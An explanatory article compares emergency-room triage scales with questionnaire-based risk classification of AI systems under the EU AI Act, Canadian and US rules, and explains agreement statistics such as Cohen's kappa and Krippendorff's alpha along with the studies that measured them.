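# How reliable are quick questionnaire-based risk classifications of AI systems

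## Quick risk classification in emergency rooms and in AI regulation

Quick risk classification means sorting cases into a few ordered risk levels, or tiers, before anyone has examined them in full. The tier determines how people treat the case, such as how soon a doctor sees a patient or which legal duties a company must meet before it sells software. Hospitals have sorted patients this way for decades. Governments now sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly, mostly with use-case questionnaires, which ask a few questions about a system's purpose and setting.

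Emergency rooms and AI regulators classify risk quickly because they lack the resources to assess every case fully. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), and many are chronically crowded. Triage nurses cannot order every test that might show who is in danger, so they use a short procedure to decide who goes first. In AI regulation, compliance effort and official attention are limited. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), by the legal scholar Gil Gasiola, explains that the European Union's definition of an AI system covers many applications that threaten nobody. Imposing heavy duties on all of them would violate proportionality, the principle that a law may burden people only as far as its aim requires. The legislators therefore added a step that sorts systems by risk before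 assigning duties.

Any such scheme needs cut-offs, the points at which a case moves from one risk level to the next. A cut-off can be a number, such as a heart rate, or a pattern of answers.

### The Emergency Severity Index

A triage scale is a rapid procedure, usually with five levels, for deciding how urgently an emergency patient must be seen. In the US, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived it in 1998. Two university hospitals adopted it in 1999 and five more in 2000, and its developers revised it based on reports from those seven sites. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI does not tie its levels to a time within which a physician should see the patient.

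The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order, and the sickest patients need only the first or second.

**Decision point A** is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now. A blocked airway, an active seizure or unresponsiveness puts the patient at level 1. Only treatments count as interventions, not diagnostic tests. A stable patient with signs of a stroke may urgently need a brain scan, but that need does not make the case level 1.

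At **decision point B**, the nurse decides whether the situation is high-risk. A patient who could easily deteriorate, has become confused or lethargic, or is in severe pain or distress may be assigned level 2. Typical cases are a fever in someone on chemotherapy and a possible ectopic pregnancy in a woman who is still stable. This step relies heavily on judgement. A pain score of 7 out of 10 requires the nurse to consider level 2, but not to assign it. A patient who rates the pain of an injured limb at 10 can wait with ice and painkillers if nerves and blood supply are intact, while someone with severe pain from a kidney stone should be assigned level 2.

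At **decision point C**, after ruling out levels 1 and 2, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need before the department can discharge, admit or transfer them. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and simple dressings do not count as resources.

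**Decision point D: are the vital signs dangerous?** For adults, the warning values are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. If a patient has any of these, the nurse reconsiders the level and can make it more urgent but not less. Two of the handbook's worked cases show how much discretion the nurse has. A 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain, whose last period was eight weeks ago, has a heart rate of 120, fast breathing and low blood pressure. She moves from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally. A 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal signs. She stays at level 3, even though her heart rate is also above 100.

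So even the numerical cut-offs in the ESI are partly prompts for an experienced nurse to use judgment. The level also depends on local practice. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that treats on examination alone, although the Emergency Nurses Association's view is that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department.

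The fifth and current version also dropped two questions from decision point B. Nurses in crowded departments had begun to choose levels based on the beds available, and colleagues sometimes pressed them to downgrade a patient for the same reason. The Association says the level must describe the patient's present risk, whatever the state of the department, so a level 2 patient stays at level 2 while waiting for a bed.

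### The questions behind Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024 and amended in July 2026. It bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. Article 6 sets the rules for deciding which systems qualify as high-risk. Gasiola recasts the whole classification as a chain of yes/no questions that assigns every system to exactly one risk level with its own set of rules. This closely resembles a triage algorithm, with the large difference that the provider, the company that develops and markets the system, answers the questions about its own product and has a stake in the result.

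The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the law, offers a six-step checklist titled *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Before considering risk, the provider checks that the product legally counts as an AI system and then establishes its intended purpose. The provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents define that purpose, so the wording of a brochure can affect the risk level.

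Under the product-safety route in the amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The 2026 amendment narrowed the first condition. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

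A system that does not qualify by that route may still do so through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the uses named within each area as a closed list, which only a formal amending act can change. Under the guidelines, human supervision of a system does not affect whether its purpose is on the list.

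Human involvement matters only at the following step, the exemption in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
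- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that belongs to one of the listed uses.

The last question is whether the system profiles people. If a system with a listed use does, it is always high-risk, even if the exemption would otherwise apply. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. The rule works roughly like decision point D in the ESI. It comes late, can only raise the risk level, and catches cases that a plausible earlier answer would have missed.

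A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the law blog Data Protection Report, the provider must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules does not help it qualify, because the Commission's draft treats modules that jointly shape a decision as a single system.

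The high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps updated.

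The guidelines are also late. Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it published a draft on 19 May, and the Service Desk was still referring to "draft Guidelines" in September. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December. Even the final version will not be law. The Commission notes in the general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Anyone who wants to test the Article 6 questions therefore has no decided cases to test them against.

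### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that compares applicants' CVs with a job description and shows the recruiter a "top five", which the recruiter may ignore. The Commission gives a nearly identical example on the Service Desk's *Employment* page. The early questions are easy to answer. The product is an AI system, and its stated purpose is to rank applicants. It is not part of a product under the Annex I safety laws, but Annex III lists its use, the recruitment and selection of people.

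The ranking tool's risk level now depends on whether the exemption applies. The Commission rejects the provider's reasonable argument that the tool only prepares a human's decision and is therefore exempt as a preparatory task. Its reasons are that the scores are a primary input to the recruiter's choice, and that a low rank can shut someone out even if the recruiter can override it. The profiling rule also makes the exemption unavailable, and it requires less analysis. Software that scores people's skills and their "cognitive, social and emotional competencies" from their personal data is evaluating them, and once the provider concedes that, there is no need to measure how much recruiters rely on the list. Oddly, the Commission does not invoke this rule for the ranking tool, though it does in a nearby example, a tool that produces risk scores from background checks.

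The classification therefore depends on whether the software evaluates applicants or only handles their paperwork. On the same page, the Commission exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, one that confirms an applicant's bar membership, and one that schedules interviews. All three are used for the same applicants in the same hiring round as the ranking tool.

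The line between the two groups is less clear than it looks from the examples. It is unclear from the page whether a searchable database that returns the best-matching CVs first, as most search tools do, is organising CVs or ranking them. The page also describes the exempt database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The slip is harmless, since either condition would be enough for the exemption, but it suggests how easily two careful readers could answer the same question differently.

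### Canada, the United States, and thresholds

Before a Canadian federal department puts an automated decision system into service, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire from the Treasury Board Secretariat with roughly a hundred questions. Answers about the system's design, its data and the decisions it affects carry points, which add up to a raw impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Answers about safeguards, such as consultation and data-quality checks, produce a separate mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result falls into one of four levels, with cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75%.

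A system with a raw score of 55% belongs to Level III, where a human must make the final decision, but deducting enough mitigation points lowers it to Level II, where the system may decide alone. Adding up points also lets several mild answers offset a grave one. In the ESI, by contrast, a patient who needs resuscitation is level 1 regardless of anything else. Similarly, under Article 6, a system for any listed use is high-risk if it profiles people.

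The US federal test, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, is the shortest. An agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, which includes effects on access to employment. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. A ranking that a recruiter consults along with interviews and references may well "materially influence" the outcome, in the EU's wording, without being "a principal basis" for it. The same tool could therefore be high-risk under the EU rules but not high-impact under the US test.

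All of these instruments classify a use of AI. Regulators and developers classify large general-purpose models, which underlie many different products, by properties of the model itself. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to need stricter rules; the AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, for example at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Both kinds of threshold are cut-offs as defined earlier, and the same questions about error apply.

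### Agreement, accuracy and the two ways of being wrong

Judging whether a level is wrong requires a reference standard, which is the best available verdict on a case's true level, reached with more time or information than the quick procedure allows. For a patient, it might be the judgement of an expert panel that has read the whole record, or what happened to the patient afterwards. Even a plausible standard, such as whether the patient was admitted to hospital, can lead a study to count a nurse's correct decision as a mistake. For example, a patient who arrives unconscious from low blood sugar is rightly level 1 but may go home the same day.

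For AI systems the choice is harder still, because "high-risk" can mean either that a court would apply the legal category or that the system is likely to hurt people. A provider can classify a system correctly in the legal sense without learning how likely it is to hurt anyone.

Compared with a reference standard, a risk classification can be too low (under-classification, or undertriage in a hospital) or too high (over-classification, or overtriage). According to Gasiola, under-classification under the AI Act leaves a system's risks unaddressed and exposes the provider to penalties, while over-classification burdens the provider with unnecessary rules.

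Sensitivity and specificity measure how often an instrument avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk cases that it puts in a high level, and specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it keeps out of the high levels. Suppose that 20 of 100 hiring tools are truly high-risk, and that a questionnaire flags 15 of those 20 along with 8 of the other 80. It under-classifies five tools, so its sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It over-classifies eight, so its specificity is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

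Accuracy in this sense is measured against the reference standard. For example, the handbook reports that nurses using the ESI assign the right level in 59% of cases. Agreement is the extent to which different people assign the same level to the same case, and it can be measured without a reference standard. Two nurses who both overlook the 28-year-old's heart rate of 120 will agree on level 3, and both will be wrong. Disagreement reveals a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. If two lawyers put the same ranking tool at different levels, at least one of them has made a mistake. Researchers can therefore look for unreliable questions by giving the same cases to several people, long before anyone has settled the right answers.

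## Agreement between raters and how triage research measures it

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two people assign to the same level. This overstates how well they agree, because some matches happen by chance. If two lawyers each pick 5 of 100 AI systems at random to flag as high-risk, they will still match on about 90 systems, since both answer "not high-risk" nearly every time.

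Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for such matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With two levels, pₑ is the product of the raters' shares of "high" ratings plus the product of their shares of "not high" ratings. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the raters do worse than chance.

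### Two kappas from the same 90%

Suppose two raters classify 100 AI systems as high-risk or not, and agree on 90 of them. In the first case, they agree that 45 are high-risk and 45 are not, and the ten disagreements split evenly, so each rater calls 50 systems high-risk and 50 not. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

In the second case, the raters agree that 90 systems are not high-risk and disagree on the other ten, again split evenly, so each rates 5 systems high-risk and 95 not. Chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The raters agree on 90% of the systems, but they never agree that a system is high-risk, so their ratings would not help anyone who needed to know which systems are.

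Kappa therefore depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are truly high-risk, because the base rate affects how often raters use each level. If the raters agree that 5 systems are high-risk and 85 are not, and still disagree on ten, kappa is 0.44. A kappa measured on one mix of cases may not apply to another. For example, a regulator might test a questionnaire on invented systems, half of them high-risk. If high-risk systems are much rarer on the market, the same people using the same questions will probably get a lower kappa there.

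Hospital data show a similar gap between percentage agreement and kappa. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* (Howlett and Atkinson, 2012), a trained nurse reviewed two months of charts from a community emergency department, almost 6,000 visits, and assigned each patient a level on the Canadian scale. The nurse's level was inconsistent with the original in only 14% of the first month's charts and 16% of the second's, but kappa was about 0.60 in both months.

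### Partial credit for near misses

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between one nurse who chooses level 2 and another who chooses level 3 as heavily as a split between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two ratings are close. On a five-level scale, linear weights give 75% of full credit to ratings one level apart and 50% to ratings two levels apart. Quadratic weights give 94% and 75%, respectively. The formula is the same except that weighted agreement replaces plain agreement, for both the observed and expected values.

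*Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) works through an example in which two pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five grades, from negative to invasive cancer. They chose the same grade for 63% of the slides, which gives a plain kappa of about 0.50. Most of their disagreements were by one grade. Partial credit for these raises the observed agreement to 0.896 and the chance agreement to 0.704, so the linearly weighted kappa is (0.896 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.65. Quadratic weights give about 0.78 for the same ratings.

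Triage studies show the same spread. In *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital*, Bergs, Verelst and colleagues (2014) trained nurses to use the index and compared the levels they assigned to written cases with the manual's answers. The nurses matched the manual in 77.5% of cases. Kappa was 0.72 unweighted, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights.

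The gap between unweighted and weighted kappa was wider still in Ghana. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues (2016) gave 25 vignettes, or short written case descriptions, to 59 senior medical students and 43 house officers, who are medical graduates in hospital training. The trainees used the South African Triage Scale, which has four levels for living patients, without specific training in it. Unweighted kappa was 0.28 for the students and 0.29 for the house officers. Linear weights raised it to 0.45 and quadratic weights to about 0.60. Whichever level the trainees chose, at least 87% of their ratings were within one level of an expert panel's, but they recognised fewer than half of the emergencies. A reader who saw only the quadratic figure, which counts as "moderate" agreement, could easily miss this.

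The nursing researcher Amir Mirhaghi has objected that weighted kappa makes triage scales look more reliable than they are. His *Comment on Alquraini et al* (2015) criticises *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi, 2015), a study from Riyadh that called the Canadian scale's reliability good. Ten nurses each classified 160 cases taken from real visits, and their raw agreement was only 52 to 61%, depending on the triage level. Mirhaghi asked how this could produce a kappa of 0.871. Part of the answer is that he mistakenly quoted the study's figure for intra-rater agreement, which measures how consistent raters are with themselves. For agreement between senior and junior nurses, the study reports a kappa of 0.770 with quadratic weights and 0.632 without.

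The objection still partly holds after this correction. Weighted kappa gives little weight to disagreements of one level, which can be dangerous in triage. In the Belgian study, nurses misclassified 37.8% of their level 2 cases, and 99.2% of those mistakes were too low, yet the quadratic coefficient for the whole exercise was 0.92. Mirhaghi also argues, less convincingly, that weighted kappa comes out too high because few patients belong at the extreme levels, where large disagreements would appear. When most patients belong in the middle, chance agreement is high, and kappa subtracts it. A narrow mix of patients should therefore tend to lower weighted kappa, much as the shortage of high-risk systems did in the second example above.

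| Who rated what | No weights | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathologists, tissue slides (Warrens) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Belgian nurses against the manual, ESI (Bergs and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ghanaian trainees, South African scale (Gyedu and colleagues) | 0.28–0.29 | 0.45 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Senior against junior Saudi nurses, Canadian scale (Alquraini and colleagues) | 0.63 | not reported | 0.77 |

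Choosing weights requires judging how much harm each kind of disagreement does. The usual weights depend only on the distance between levels, so a split between levels 2 and 3 counts the same as one between levels 4 and 5, although the first may delay treatment for a heart attack and the second for a sprain. Van der Wulp and van Stel found that reported reliability falls when the weights reflect the severity of mistriage (*Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*). With weights designed for triage, Bergs and colleagues got 0.79, well below their figure with quadratic weights. According to *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients*, the reporting guidelines for agreement studies recommend kappa-type measures but do not say which weights to choose. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the unweighted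 one.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but a test of a triage scale or a questionnaire may involve dozens. Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters, and it still works when some ratings are missing. It is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two ratings of the same case differ, and Dₑ is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. If three lawyers classify a system and one dissents, two of the three pairs of ratings differ.

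In the first example above, with 45 systems jointly high and 45 jointly not high, the raters differ on 10 of 100 systems, so Dₒ is 0.10. Half of the 200 pooled ratings are "high", so the probability that two ratings drawn from the pool differ, Dₑ, is 100/199, or 0.503. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.503 = 0.80, the same as kappa. In the second example, only 10 of the pooled ratings are "high", so Dₑ falls to 0.095 and alpha is about −0.05, again the same as kappa. Nominal alpha treats all disagreements alike, while ordinal alpha gives more weight to disagreements between categories that are further apart, much as weighted kappa does.

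Researchers describe these numbers using labels that are conventions, so a coefficient of 0.65 can be called "substantial" in one article and "poor" in another. On the scale that Gyedu and colleagues use, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". Researchers who use alpha are usually stricter. They call agreement reliable from 0.80 upwards, draw only cautious conclusions between 0.67 and 0.79, and treat anything lower as poor.

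### What triage scales achieve

Meta-analyses combine the coefficients from many studies into one estimate. The pooled coefficient for the ESI is about 0.79, a figure Mirhaghi cites from his own earlier meta-analysis in *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* (2023). *The reliability of the Australasian Triage Scale* (2015) pools six studies and reports a coefficient of 0.43, with better agreement on adults than on children.

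The differences between scales are largest in paediatric triage. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, pooled 13 studies and found a weighted kappa of 0.81 for the ESI, 0.76 for the Manchester scale, 0.57 for the Canadian scale and 0.25 for the Australasian one. They attribute the ESI's high agreement to its simple structure and objective criteria. But in a letter three years later, Mirhaghi called the criteria for levels 1 and 2 subjective and said that nurses need considerable expertise to apply them. The ESI's decision point B, where the nurse judges whether a situation is high-risk, fits the later description better.

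The ranking is also uncertain. The Manchester figure comes from a single study, and the Australasian one from a few Australian studies. Two later studies raised the ESI's unweighted figure from 0.67 to 0.79. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage*, found a weighted kappa of 0.73 for the Australasian scale when nurses triaged 254 patients on the spot in a general hospital in China. These were adults, so the result does not contradict the 0.25 for children, but it makes it hard to call the scale itself unreliable, because the coefficient also depends on who uses the scale and which patients they see.

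*Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research on adults up to early 2009 and was harsher. It judged the evidence on agreement to be limited for one scale and insufficient or missing for all the others, largely because studies chose or described their nurses and patients poorly. Results for the Canadian scale alone ranged from an unweighted kappa of 0.20 to a weighted kappa of 0.84. In one of the larger studies, 423 Swedish nurses classified 18 written cases on that scale. Agreement was 85% at level 1 (the most urgent), 65% at level 5 (the least urgent) and 32 to 40% at the three levels between.

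### Written cases, live patients and experts

Most of these studies used vignettes, which are inexpensive and let many people rate the same case, but may overstate agreement. *Reliability and validity of the emergency severity index for pediatric triage* (2009) measured agreement on both written cases and actual patients at five hospitals. The weighted kappa was 0.77 when 155 nurses rated 40 written cases, but 0.57 when a triage nurse and a research nurse independently rated 498 children. This is probably because a vignette gives everyone the same facts, whereas nurses at the bedside choose their own questions and may notice different things.

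Other results do not show such a gap. Ebrahimi and colleagues found pooled agreement of 0.74 for written cases and 0.71 for live patients, a difference well within the margin of error. They also cite an earlier study in which agreement was higher for live patients, 0.9 against 0.76, perhaps because a patient's appearance gives clues that a written case lacks. A badly written vignette can also lower agreement. In a French study that Mirhaghi discusses, nurses rated the same cases twice, and the kappa between their first and second ratings was only 0.33. For nursing students it was 0.18. Mirhaghi suspects that the cases left out vital signs or symptoms, and raters imagined the missing details differently each time.

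The choice between written and live cases matters for AI questionnaires because a written description settles the facts in advance. If ten people classify the same one-page account of a hiring tool, their agreement shows how clearly the questions apply to that account. In practice the provider writes the account, and a test using written cases cannot detect differences in how two providers might describe identical products.

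Whom the researchers compare also matters. In the paediatric meta-analysis, pairs of nurses reached a weighted kappa of 0.75, while nurses and experts reached 0.66. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but one would expect a gap in this direction if nurses shared habits that experts did not. Physicians and experts agreed most, at 0.84, although this figure comes from one study. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the experts, who usually run the research, had picked physicians much like themselves. In the thesis *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, which covers two systems, Van der Wulp found "substantial" agreement on the Manchester scale but also substantial rates of mistriage.

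### Merging four levels into two

Many AI rules sort systems into only two levels, high-risk and everything else. An ambulance study from Sweden suggests that people do not agree more easily on two levels than on four or five, even though two levels leave fewer ways to differ.

Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, asked 34 ambulance nurses to classify 30 vignettes on a local version of the South African scale. The nurse first adds up a score from the patient's vital signs and mobility, which gives a colour: green, yellow, orange or red. The nurse then checks a list of warning symptoms and conditions, called discriminators, any of which can raise the colour. Finally, the nurse may raise it further on personal judgement, which happened in about a fifth of assessments. Alpha was 0.60 with four levels, but fell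 to 0.47 when the researchers merged green with yellow and orange with red to distinguish only between urgent and non-urgent patients.

Merging green with yellow and orange with red removed the disagreements within each pair, leaving only disagreements about whether a patient was urgent. In four of the 30 vignettes, the nurses split almost evenly on that question. For one patient, all 34 nurses rated the vital signs green but disagreed about whether a single discriminator on the list applied. Sixteen decided that it did and moved the patient to orange, while eighteen left the patient at green.

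The fall in alpha from 0.60 to 0.47 is weaker evidence than it appears. Deshayes and colleagues used the ordinal version of alpha for four levels and the nominal version for two, so part of the fall may come from the change of statistic. The confidence intervals, 0.42 to 0.71 and 0.33 to 0.60, also overlap. Merging levels does not always reduce agreement, either. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that in almost any table with three or more categories, merging one pair raises kappa and merging another lowers it. In his example, 200 couples each chose one of three personality descriptions for their eldest child, with a kappa of 0.49. Merging two of the descriptions changes kappa to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on the pair.

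An overall coefficient can hide poor agreement at the cut-off that matters. Warrens showed in 2011 that linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of the separate kappas at each possible cut-off. The two pathologists had an overall weighted kappa of 0.65. Their kappa was 0.78 at the cut-off between negative slides and all others, but only 0.46 at the cut-off between cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and cancer that has begun to. If treatment depends on the second distinction, 0.46 is the relevant figure.

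The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no rules such as Article 6 of the AI Act or the US "high-impact" test. They have one cut-off, so there are no near misses, and any disagreement is about whether the full set of duties applies to a system. A good agreement coefficient on a five-level scale is therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree on such a rule. Canada's questionnaire has four levels, but the same problem arises between Levels II and III, where government policy starts to require a human to make the final decision. A test of any of these instruments should measure agreement at the cut-off and include enough borderline cases to do so, because easy cases, such as a spam filter, would raise the percentage of agreement without showing whether raters agree on the borderline ones.

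Differences in strictness between the Swedish nurses explained little of their disagreement. In the researchers' statistical model, the variance between nurses was 0.25, against 7.84 between cases. Years of experience and specialist training did not predict whether a nurse chose a high level either. The model tested only how readily nurses chose the urgent levels, so experienced nurses may still agree more with each other. But the results suggest that the nurses had similar standards overall and read particular cases differently, especially those with vague symptoms and near-normal vital signs. If the same is true of AI questionnaires, a regulator would gain more from rewriting the questions that raters answer differently than from searching for lenient assessors.

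## Whether people agree when they classify AI systems

Researchers have run far fewer tests of how people classify AI systems than of how nurses classify patients. In the two main experiments, researchers compared several people's ratings of the same AI systems. Both experiments predate the final text of the AI Act. The first used trial frameworks from 2020, and the second used the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Two other studies, one from before the final text and one from after it, recorded how often classification was difficult but did not compare different people's answers.

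### Four trial frameworks and 361 online respondents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran the larger experiment. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes four frameworks that CSET developed with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Frameworks A, B and C covered a system's autonomy (how much it does without a human) and its impact (how much harm it could do). Framework D covered nine properties, including the sector, the users and the structure of the data.

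CSET recruited 361 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Each participant read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system or a credit-scoring tool, and chose a level for each property. Together they made 1,831 classifications, and the average session took just under 11 minutes.

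On average, respondents matched the experts' answer for 51% of the properties they rated. On a three-level question, random guessing would match a third of the time. Respondents did best with Framework C, where they matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings but only 48% of autonomy ratings.

Respondents also agreed with each other more about impact than about autonomy. CSET called a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level. With Framework C, five of eight systems had a consistent rating for impact, but only two did for autonomy. The autonomy result matters more for current rules, because the exemption in Article 6(3) and the US "high-impact" test both depend on how much a system's output shapes a human decision.

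CSET also calculated how often any two respondents agreed. The figure was 94% for the impact of the missile defence system and 28% for the autonomy of two systems under Framework A, one that scores the quality of face photographs and one that helps aircraft crews spot people in the water. Respondents had almost no shared view on the autonomy of these two systems, since Framework A has four levels and 25% of pairs would have agreed even if respondents had split evenly among them.

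In the first round, CSET randomly gave about half of the people using Framework A a rubric, a table summarising the levels. People without the rubric matched the experts on only 43% of ratings. Those with it did better, and the difference was statistically significant on a fairly lenient (one-tailed) test. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a summary helps.

The evidence for descriptive labels is weaker. Framework C called its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception", and Aiken credits these labels with better results than "high", "medium" and "low". But Framework B used the vague labels "significant", "some" and "minimal" and produced similar agreement on autonomy. C's overall lead over B came mainly from impact, for which both frameworks used the same three labels. Framework A produced less agreement on autonomy than either, but it also had longer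 definitions and an extra level, and CSET tested it in an earlier round with a different set of systems.

**The experts also disagreed on some systems.** Usually three to five experts classified each system, though sometimes only one did, and CSET merged their answers into a single label. Aiken reports these disagreements and says that merging the answers required decisions without complete knowledge of the system, so she considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency. One system predicts harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Of the respondents who used Framework D, 76% rated its autonomy as medium, while the expert label was low. It is hard to say from the description that the respondents were wrong.

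It is also unclear how much expertise would have helped. Respondents who said they knew AI well did no better than the others. Eleven US government staff who took the survey matched the expert labels 58% of the time, against 52% for the online respondents, but eleven people are too few to tell whether the groups really differ.

### A decision tree for the draft AI Act

In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested how people classify AI systems under the draft AI Act. They turned the Commission's proposal into a 20-question decision tree that assigns a system to one of four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited risk (which carries transparency duties) or minimal risk. Seven people with a legal background and nine with a technical one each classified four systems using only their own understanding of the Act, then four others using the tree.

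Four of the eight cases were "obvious" because the draft itself dealt with them. One was a spam filter, and another was remote biometric identification of political protesters. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases, such as a social robot that helps treat children with autism. The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases.

Accuracy on those rose from 65.6% without the tree to 71.9% with it, or from 21 right answers out of 32 to 23. The lawyers and the others each gained one right answer, the lawyers out of 14 and the others out of 18. Hanif and colleagues remark that the lawyers gained more, 7.1 percentage points against 5.6, and suggest that the tree helped them structure their knowledge, but the percentages differ only because the lawyers gave fewer answers.

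Even the two extra answers may not be due to the tree. Everyone worked without the tree first, so they had practised by the time they used it. The groups also differed, because the cases rotated among participants. One lawyer classified all four obvious cases without the tree and none with it, while two others did the reverse.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Participants | Obvious, no tree | Obvious, with tree | Non-obvious, no tree | Non-obvious, with tree |
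|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background (7) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Technical background (9) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone (16) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All of these figures are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even cautious conclusions. With the tree, agreement on the non-obvious cases was close to chance. Some disagreement on those cases was to be expected, because the researchers themselves listed two possible levels for two of the four. But agreement was also poor on the obvious cases, which included a spam filter.

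The decision tree raised agreement only among people with a technical background on obvious cases. Hanif and colleagues suspect that lawyers classify intuitively and that the tree makes them agree less. Another possible reason is that the tree replaces one overall judgement with many small ones, and a different answer to any of them can change the risk level of a borderline case. The Swedish ambulance nurses similarly disagreed over a single item on a checklist. However, the differences in agreement are too small to be conclusive, because each case had only eight ratings per condition and the paper gives no margins of error.

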